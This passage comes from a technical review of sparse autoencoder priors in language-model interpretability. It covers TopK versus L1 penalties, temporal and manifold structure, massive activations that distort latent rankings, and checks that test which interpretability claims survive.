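Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each position, they took activation vectors from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and estimated their effective rank,

1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared length along the principal directions. If the vectors spread evenly over k directions, each share is 1/k and the effective rank is k. It rose steadily with position. In a stationary surrogate, which they made by shuffling the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant.

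They also measured the cosine similarity between activation vectors 5 to 20 tokens apart and found that it varied with position. The surrogate for this test replaces every similarity at a given distance with the average for that distance, so it doesn't vary with position. In a third test, they projected each activation vector onto the space spanned by the preceding ones. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. This test uses a separate baseline instead of a stationary surrogate. For comparison, a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 22% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Unrelated text would probably capture more than 22%, because all texts share some directions, so not all of the 80% is due to the particular context.

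*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* isolates the effect of context by comparing ordinary documents with sequences of sentences from different documents, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a latent fired, later activation vectors stayed aligned with its atom for longer in the ordinary documents. Earlier latent values also helped to reconstruct later activation vectors, but only when both came from the same document. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) also attributes temporal correlations in activations to persistent latents. Together, these results are strong evidence against independence across tokens.

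The evidence that later tokens have more active features is weaker. Lubana and colleagues treat the effective rank as roughly the number of concepts needed to explain an activation, but they calculate it across texts. Suppose every token has exactly one active feature and all features are orthogonal. If the first token of a text can have any of 10 features and the 500th any of 1,000, the effective rank rises from 10 to 1,000 even though each token still has one active feature. The rise does contradict the assumption that features have the same distribution at every position, as do the latents that Sun and colleagues found to track a token's position.

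Reconstruction error is another indirect clue to the number of active features. Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that they may contain more features. *Gemma Scope* (2024) measured the error by token position in Gemma 2 9B. For attention layers, it rose quickly over the first few tokens and was almost flat after 100. For MLP layers, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. If the error rises because more features are active, most of the increase in active features happens early in the text.

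### What each penalty holds constant

Even if later tokens do contain more features, the penalties differ in whether they prevent an SAE from representing them.

| Penalty or rule | The same at every position | Number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | The number of active latents | Cannot vary |
| BatchTopK in training | The total for each batch | Can vary between tokens, with a fixed average |
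| BatchTopK after training | One threshold for all latents | Can vary, and so can the average |
| L0, as in JumpReLU | The price of an active latent and each latent's threshold | Can vary |
| L1 | The price per unit of strength | Can vary |

An L1 or JumpReLU SAE can use more latents late in a text, because the prior sets only the penalty on active latents, and the number that activate depends on the activation vector. Suppose early tokens have 64 active features and late tokens have 128, in a dictionary of 16,384 latents with σ = 1. The spike-and-slab formula gives a threshold of 3.3 for the early tokens and 3.1 for the late ones. Using an L0 penalty with a threshold of 3.3 throughout therefore misses only the additional late-token features with strengths between 3.1 and 3.3. A TopK SAE with k = 64 has latents for only half of the features on late tokens. Lubana and colleagues' objection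 to a constant number of latents is therefore much stronger for TopK than for L1 or JumpReLU.

Treating tokens as independent also has a limited effect on training. The average loss depends only on how often each activation vector occurs, so moving activation vectors between texts would not change which dictionary is best. Merging features that occur on the same token can lower the loss, but a feature's persistence from one token to the next provides no similar way to lower it. However, the loss does not use information from the preceding tokens, so if two codes fit a token equally well, it does not favour the one that agrees with those tokens.

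### Support switching

A limit on active latents can also make nearly identical activation vectors look unrelated in the SAE's code. Suppose activation vectors near some point vary in m independent directions, but the SAE can use only K latents, with K smaller than m. As long as the same K latents are active, the decoder can only produce vectors in a flat K-dimensional region, so it cannot reproduce all m directions of variation. Lubana and colleagues conclude that an SAE with low error must change its set of active latents between some neighbouring activation vectors, which they call support switching.

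The proof works only if the error is small compared with the size of the region. A single set of latents can approximate a small enough region well, so an SAE with some error can use the same latents within each region and switch between regions. The result also assumes a fixed K. Under an L1 or L0 penalty, the SAE can add latents instead of switching if this lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty.

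### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation vector into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer, which language models use to combine information from earlier tokens, builds the predictable part as a weighted average over the context. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel part. The prior that latents are independent and identically distributed applies only to the novel latents, and the predictable code need not be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE (79% for both on web text).

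The predictable code contained structure that was faint or missing in standard SAE codes. In 50 synthetic stories with known event boundaries, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes, and tokens from different events had dissimilar ones. Standard SAE codes generally had low similarity in both cases, and clustering them mostly grouped tokens by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable code grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

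Another test used a random walk over a three-by-three grid of words. The model received only the sequence of words and had to infer which words were neighbours. The predictable code reproduced the grid clearly, but the SAE codes did so only partly. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the code at the last token with that of another word on the grid. With the predictable code, this changed the model's next-word predictions as intended for four of the nine words. It did not work with any of the standard SAEs.

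Some of the smoothness comes from the method itself, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the tokens are. The grid intervention is better evidence that the language model uses this structure, though it succeeded for fewer than half the words. The method also depends on the layer. The predictable part no longer dominated about 81% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, and Lubana and colleagues suggest the standard SAE's prior may suit such deep layers.

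*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives each latent a simple memory instead. If a is the sparse activation on the current token, the latent's state h is

h(t) = r h(t − 1) + (1 − r) a(t)

Training sets r separately for each latent. At r = 0.99, half of the state remains after about 69 tokens. Learning these values adds around 16,000 parameters, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis, and the method reconstructs activations more accurately for the same budget. Most latents ended up with short timescales, and a small group with long ones. A probe using the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as one whose latents were chosen using subject labels. These results suggest that treating tokens separately is a fair approximation for most latents but a poor one for those that track context. Smoothing the latents of an already trained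 SAE worked less well, so part of the benefit comes from learning the latents and their timescales together.

### The geometry built into an encoder

The formula x = Dz + ε gives each latent one direction, but the encoder affects which activation vectors can make it fire. Hindupur and colleagues describe the encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which replaces the map's output with the nearest point in a given set. For ReLU, the set contains every list with no negative entries. For TopK, the lists must also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which turns each latent on or off.

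A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a plane, so it can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a plane separates the activation vectors with the concept from those without it. TopK instead separates concepts mainly by angle. It also uses the same number of latents for every concept, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. In 128 dimensions, they used clusters that filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU did not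 have this limitation, and they used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Their alternative, SpaDE, measures how far an activation vector is from a set of learned prototypes. It multiplies the negative squared distances by a scale factor, then finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the latents. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4 and the scale factor is 1, the latents are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The number of active latents can vary, and a latent can fire in a small region around its prototype. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, and in a vision model they did the same for a few of the ten object classes.

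These experiments favour SpaDE because each example belongs to a single concept. In superposition, an activation vector is a sum of many features, and a prototype for every combination would be impractical. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, and warn that SpaDE can learn latents that are too specialised. Their experiments are better evidence that the encoder's geometry matters than that SpaDE's geometry suits language models.

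### How a sparse prior tiles a circle

Some concepts appear to need more than one direction. In several language models, the average activation vectors for the seven weekdays lie around a circle in calendar order. A circle spans a plane, so no single direction can represent it.

Suppose a feature moves around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. Since latents cannot be negative, a simple dictionary for it has four atoms, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. At angle θ, the active latents have strengths |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The L1 penalty is their sum, which is 1 on an axis and about 1.41 halfway between two axes. Adding more evenly spaced atoms brings every point on the circle closer to one of them.

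| Atoms around the circle | Average L1 for exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.023 |
| 36 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

Both an L1 penalty and a strict limit on active latents therefore favour tiling, in which many narrow latents each cover a short arc. The extra latents lower the loss even though four can already reconstruct the whole circle.

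The independent exponential prior causes this by making points on the axes more probable than points between them at the same distance from the centre. A prior that depends only on that distance, p ∝ exp(−β√(z₁² + z₂²)), has the same density at every angle. If both coordinates can be positive or negative, its penalty is 1 everywhere on the circle, so adding atoms would not reduce it.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that if a feature varies in d dimensions and only k latents can be active, with k smaller than d, the number of atoms needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d − k)/k). With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many atoms for a circle and at least about four times as many for a three-dimensional feature.

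A typical limit of 64 active latents is far above the dimension of a ring, so this bound does not force an SAE to split the weekdays. The L1 penalty still favours splitting, because soft thresholding leaves an error along each axis and an atom pointing between the axes can reduce several of these errors at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such an atom lowers the average L1 loss when the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and λ is not too large. They do not claim this for TopK.

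They propose selecting whole groups of atoms instead of single ones, with several coordinates to describe variation within each active group. In Mistral-7B, the largest contributions to the representation of months came from 12 latents in a standard SAE but only two groups in their grouped SAE. One group contained all the months as a complete ring. On GPT-2 with matched budgets, the grouped SAE had less absorption but reconstructed activations less accurately.

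### Curved concepts in language models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK. A concept manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space whose points correspond to values of a concept, such as temperature or colour. An SAE captures the manifold compactly if one small group of latents can reconstruct all of it. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate parts. Dilution lies between these extremes, with many latents covering overlapping parts of the manifold.

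None of the designs achieved compact capture in Llama. The best reconstruction required many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and individual latents covered only limited ranges. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with a particular final digit, while others indicated the decade. But on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds, a TopK SAE captured them best with k near 4 and did worse at both lower and higher values. Sparse training therefore does not rule out capture, but capture seems to require a limit on active latents that matches the data.

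Groups of latents still captured the geometry. Bhalla and colleagues chose three latents for weekdays and three for colours, and recovered the continuous shapes by projecting the activation vectors onto the space spanned by each group's atoms. To find groups without labels, they fitted an Ising model. After accounting for how often each latent fires, the model gives a pair a positive coupling if they tend to fire together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. The resulting groups included temperature, colour and political bias. Grouping latents by the directions of their atoms worked poorly, because atoms for different parts of one manifold may not be similar.

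Latents that tile a manifold also violate the independence prior, since a latent for Tuesday is less likely to fire when one for Monday does. Bhalla and colleagues consider this kind of grouping unreliable when latents respond to several concepts, and recommend it only until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

### A ring or seven points?

Tiling loses information only if the positions between the tiles mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation vector at the weekday token around the ring at layer 2 and measured how the model's later activations and output changed. Both changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as expected if the weekdays are seven separate states.

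Earlier work had suggested that positions between two days on the ring might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a movement of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

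Uncertainty between two days also did not produce activations in the gap between them. As a prompt became less definite, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre. A single latent for that day could represent this change by activating more weakly. In natural text, context shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

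Some evidence points to a continuous ring. Bhalla and colleagues found that the output probabilities changed smoothly as they steered from Wednesday to Thursday. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they steered near the output, where the activation affects the output more directly. They acknowledge that the words for the weekdays contribute substantially to the seven-part pattern in sensitivity, but some of the pattern remained after they excluded those words from the output.

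If the model has seven weekday states, seven narrow latents describe them better than two continuous coordinates, and a sparse prior that favours tiling would give a reasonable answer. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

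## Which interpretability claims does a wrong prior mislead?

A mismatch between the prior and the model's features does harm when it leads someone to a false conclusion about the model. Splitting the weekdays into seven latents, for example, does little harm if the model treats them as seven states. Different conclusions depend on different assumptions. Researchers who use SAEs commonly make five claims: that a certain feature matters most, that a dictionary explains nearly all of the activations, that the model has a certain feature, that a concept is absent from a text, and that the latents are the model's own units.

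### "This feature matters most"

Researchers often rank the importance of latents by setting each one to zero in turn and measuring how much worse the language model predicts the next token. The ranking is informative if the activations determine which latents the SAE uses. TopK weakens this condition because, under its matching prior, all strengths of an active latent are equally likely.

Delisle and Tan tested such rankings in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models, usually five per model with different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with an atom from another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

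The cause is massive activations, in which a few entries take enormous values on a few tokens. Early layers write these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that draw much of the model's attention. Variance depends on squared values, so these few entries dominate it. Across the ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

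One atom aligned with PC1 can reconstruct an activation vector along PC1. Two atoms tilted by an angle θ to opposite sides of PC1 can also do it, because their sideways parts cancel. If the vector has length 1, each tilted atom needs a strength of 1/(2 cos θ). The tilt can be in any direction at right angles to PC1, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. If two runs tilt their atoms in perpendicular directions, atoms from different runs have a cosine similarity of cos²θ.

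| Tilt of each atom | Sum of strengths (L1) | Similarity between runs | Squared error without one atom | Squared error without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 1 |

The TopK loss is zero in every row. Under an exponential prior with β = 1, the strengths at 30 degrees are about a hundred times as probable as those at 80 degrees. The importance ranking goes wrong in the last two columns, where removing one atom at 80 degrees does eight times as much damage as removing both, because nothing cancels the remaining atom's sideways part.

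The trained SAEs fit this account. Each had 38 to 106 latents partly aligned with PC1, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of these partly aligned latents recurred in another run. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was orthogonal to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The two Gemma 2 models, in which PC1 accounted for the least variance, did not have the problem, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents recurred.

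Adding a small L1 term to the TopK loss tests the role of the flat prior on strengths. On GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned latents rose from about 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of them now recurred. Different runs therefore reached much the same decomposition, though not the simplest one, which would replace the tilted atoms with a single aligned atom.

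A comparison of SAE designs points the same way. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

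The three designs with a flat prior on strengths do badly when PC1 dominates, and L1 does well everywhere. Gated SAEs are an intermediate case because they apply the L1 penalty to the scores that switch latents on, not to the strengths. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the strengths raised recurrence from 11% to 98%. But Gated SAEs did well on Pythia-1.4B and Llama without that penalty, so its absence cannot fully explain the poor results.

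How a latent is removed also matters. Setting it to zero breaks the cancellation, but replacing its value with another of its own non-zero values may not. With such replacements, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without a fix, compared with only 27.5% on Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan fix the problem by removing PC1 from the SAE's input. They subtract the average activation vector, then the component along PC1, and train the SAE to reconstruct what is left. They add both parts back before passing the reconstruction to the language model, so the model keeps the signal it needs for attention sinks.

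This raised recurrence among the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the models where the top latents had been less reproducible than the rest. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 0.8% to 33.9% in every model tested, probably because the SAE can now use some of its latents for other things. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

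For an existing SAE, it is enough to leave latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of the latents in use, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The new top latents had much smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one of them raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

A steering test suggests that the corrected rankings are more useful, but not enough on their own. The test used five latents chosen from the top 50 to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Steering with the original rankings never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected rankings, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

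### "The dictionary explains 99% of the activations"

This claim depends more on the likelihood than on the prior over latents. The model x = Dz + ε assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction, so it weights squared error equally in all directions. Explained variance uses the same weighting. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, an SAE can get a nearly perfect score by reconstructing only that direction.

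Let w be the share of variance along PC1, and let U be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Then

U(total) = w U(PC1) + (1 − w) U(rest)

When the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, PC1 adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance, so U(rest) ≈ U(total)/(1 − w), where U is the fraction of variance left unexplained and w is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The unexplained fraction was therefore about 890 times larger outside PC1 than for the total variance.

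Many public dictionaries largely avoid this problem. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total unexplained fraction. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high. For Qwen Scope it was about a hundred times as high, but the difference almost disappeared without extreme activations, which the Qwen Scope developers had also left out of training. OpenAI's SAEs benefit from rescaling each activation vector first. When the same GPT-2 dictionary was measured in the original units, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total.

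Even without a dominant direction, explained variance gives more weight to common features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features with firing rates from about three in a million to 6%. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them frequent ones. A feature that fires on three tokens in a million contributes so little variance that missing it barely affects the score. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered rare features, including those a safety researcher may most want to find.

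### "The model has this feature"

A sparse prior can fit structure that the model did not learn. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with TopK SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens had activated that latent.

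The scores for random and trained weights were similar in the larger models but differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, using a new vector each time a token appeared. The scores then fell to near chance, so the test could detect a lack of structure.

One explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that random weights preserve this structure. If x = Dz + ε, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

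Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result has the same sparse values z and a new dictionary, WD. In toy experiments, random networks with a ReLU layer made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes in real transformers.

In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The explanation scores did not reflect this clear difference. A latent for a single word may accurately describe a random model, since the model receives different inputs for different words, but it is not evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores cannot establish that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

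*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline forced every atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and a test of editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72).

Training can still change the atoms in this baseline considerably, since each can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of a learned direction perpendicular to it. When the atoms were fully frozen, the explained variance of a JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Still, the constrained atoms would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with a feature they had learned to track, so good scores evidently do not require atoms that point close to the model's features.

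A narrower claim is that a latent carries information about a particular concept. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept such as sentiment by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits these false discoveries with a statistical method called knockoffs. The method gives each latent an artificial partner with the same pattern of correlations but no extra information about the labels. A classifier then uses both, and the latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its partner's. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to have a positive or negative score, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are false.

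Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M SAE on 4,096 film-review sentences, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries on average. The method selected 129 of them, about a quarter. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, which is too strong, because a latent for cooking terms may be genuine but unrelated to sentiment.

The 10% limit also depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian in its place. SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative, so Gaussian partners are poor copies of them and the limit may not hold. A wrong prior can therefore also mislead a test of whether latents are real.

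### "The concept is absent here"

An inactive latent shows that a concept is absent only if the latent fires whenever the model represents that concept. Absorption breaks this condition because a general latent can stay off when a more specific one fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against equating an inactive latent with absent information.

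In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated how often latents miss texts that they should detect. They gave a language model 15 text samples that activated a latent, asked for ten similar ones and checked how many of the new texts also activated it. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of those they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

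Poor imitations do not seem to explain the misses. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Most of the interpretable latents passed the test, and only about 6% missed half or more of the similar texts. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude roughly four-fifths of their sample because those latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. The remaining latents may be simpler than average. Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, which fits the finding that absorption is worse in wide dictionaries. However, the test does not show why a latent missed a given text.

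A latent can have the right atom but never fire for the feature. Bal counted a feature in a toy model as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 recovered features never activated their matching latent, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

Some of these failures involve two features that point in opposite directions. If the comparison ignores sign, one atom matches both, but a latent that cannot be negative fires for only one. In other cases, TopK set the latent to zero because other latents had larger activations. In a published GPT-2 SAE, Bal found matching atoms for 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem also occurs outside toy models.

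### "These are the model's own units"

If the latents were the model's own units, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

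They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents.

Additional runs kept producing new latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Latents unique to one run had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement between runs fell with wider dictionaries and rose with longer training.

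Some of the differences between runs may lie in how they divide a region of activation space rather than in which region they represent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in similar low-dimensional subspaces. We would expect this if the data determined a plane, for example, but not the axes within it. They also found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text.

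The massive-activation results, in which the most important latents were the least stable, conflict with this less than they seem to, because the reversal mainly affects the top of the ranking. Over all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility in every model. Removing PC1 barely changed overall agreement, with 44% to 68% of latents recurring. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not why so many ordinary latents are unstable too.

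Runs can agree and still be wrong. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs agree more across runs than TopK SAEs, but L1 SAEs also shrink activations and absorb features, so their runs can share the same mistake. A strong enough prior can also make runs agree by overriding much of the data. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan increased the added L1 term until 93% of all latents recurred across runs. By then only about eight latents were active per token, and the SAE left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, up from 23%.

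### How much of the harm comes from the prior?

The best evidence against a prior comes from changing the penalty and keeping everything else fixed. Adding an L1 term to TopK on GPT-2 comes close, because the encoder, the data and the number of active latents stayed essentially the same. The result shows that a flat prior on strengths was necessary for most of the instability, but not that it was sufficient. When Delisle and Tan kept the TopK loss and started one atom along PC1, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. The prior left many solutions nearly tied, and the starting point affected which one training reached.

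Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement across seeds to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima. That is probably part of the explanation, but L1 SAEs also have a non-convex loss and agree much more across seeds. The penalty evidently affects how many different solutions training can end in.

SAEs can also fail when their prior is nearly right. In another experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all 3,200 features fired independently at the same rate, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct average L0. BatchTopK's prior fits such data better than TopK's, because the number of active features varies from input to input. Yet TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The cause must lie mainly in the optimisation or the one-pass encoder, but the experiment cannot separate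 the two.

The training algorithm can also affect sparsity directly. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) alternates between improving the encoder by gradient descent and solving exactly for the best decoder. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced sparser codes than ordinary training and did better when training data were scarce. Two SAEs can therefore have the same matching prior and still differ in how many latents they use.

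Some differences between SAEs may be measurement noise. Chanin reran benchmark metrics on the same SAE with different random seeds and found more variation than researchers usually assume. Variants of the same design were hard to distinguish even with the most reliable metric, a version of sparse probing. Small gaps, such as 0.69 against the constrained baseline's 0.72, are therefore weak evidence either way.

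Of the five claims, a better prior would most help those about rankings distorted by massive activations and features that seem absent because of absorption. Correcting an inflated explained-variance score requires a better noise model or metric. A comparison with a random model would still be necessary under any prior, because the text itself contains sparse structure.

### What survives if SAEs only generate hypotheses

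Peng and colleagues offer the strongest defence of SAEs against these results, which is that an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts when researchers don't yet know what to look for. When researchers already know the concept, they can train a classifier on the original activations, which contain at least as much information as the SAE's reconstruction. In one evaluation the paper reviews, with 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on the activations.

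Their examples include finding what predicts clicks on news headlines or a member of Congress's party. Researchers in such studies have used latents to identify candidate concepts, such as direct requests in headlines and criticism of inaction in speeches. They can then label new texts for a concept without using the SAE and test whether it predicts the outcome. A wrong prior may lead researchers to miss good hypotheses or consider bad ones, but it cannot make a false hypothesis pass a sound independent test.

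The defence is less complete when the hypothesis is about the language model itself. If the question is why people click on headlines, it doesn't matter whether the model learned the concept or its activations just carry it over from the text. But Peng and colleagues also want to use SAEs to find which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. For those questions, the results from random transformers matter, and the researcher needs evidence from the model's own computation.

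The five claims survive in weaker forms, each with its own check.

| Claim | What a researcher can keep | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This feature matters most | Removing this latent from this SAE harms the model's predictions | Repeat with other seeds and leave out latents aligned with PC1 |
| The dictionary explains 99% | The dictionary captures the directions with most variance | Measure the error outside PC1 |
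| The model has this feature | The activations carry information about the concept | Compare with a random-weight model, then intervene on the trained one |
| The concept is absent here | This latent did not fire | Train a probe on labelled examples |
| These are the model's own units | The latents are one list of candidates | Train several SAEs and compare or pool their latents |

Interventions need care too. Replacing an activation vector with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the effect of the edit mixes with reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the decoded latents to the original vector:

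x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ contains the edited latents. This isolates the edit, though the model might never produce the new vector on its own. Even a successful edit shows only that the direction can influence the output, not that the model normally uses it that way.

A clear explanation of a latent also cannot replace an intervention on it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability with how well its latents steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared among latents selected for their strong effect on the model's next-token predictions.

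## Can a better prior be chosen and tested?

The plain L1, L0 and TopK penalties treat all latents alike, and as independent or nearly independent. Some alternatives learn the rates and scales from the activations. Others build in relations between latents, or score a dictionary by how short a code it gives.

### Learning the rate and the scale

The spike-and-slab Lasso keeps the two parts of the spike-and-slab prior but makes both of them Laplace distributions, one very narrow and one wide. Bai, Ročková and George (2021), in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO*, present it as a bridge between the Lasso and the point-mass spike. For a latent that cannot be negative, the prior is

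p(z) = (1 − π) β₀ exp(−β₀z) + π β₁ exp(−β₁z)

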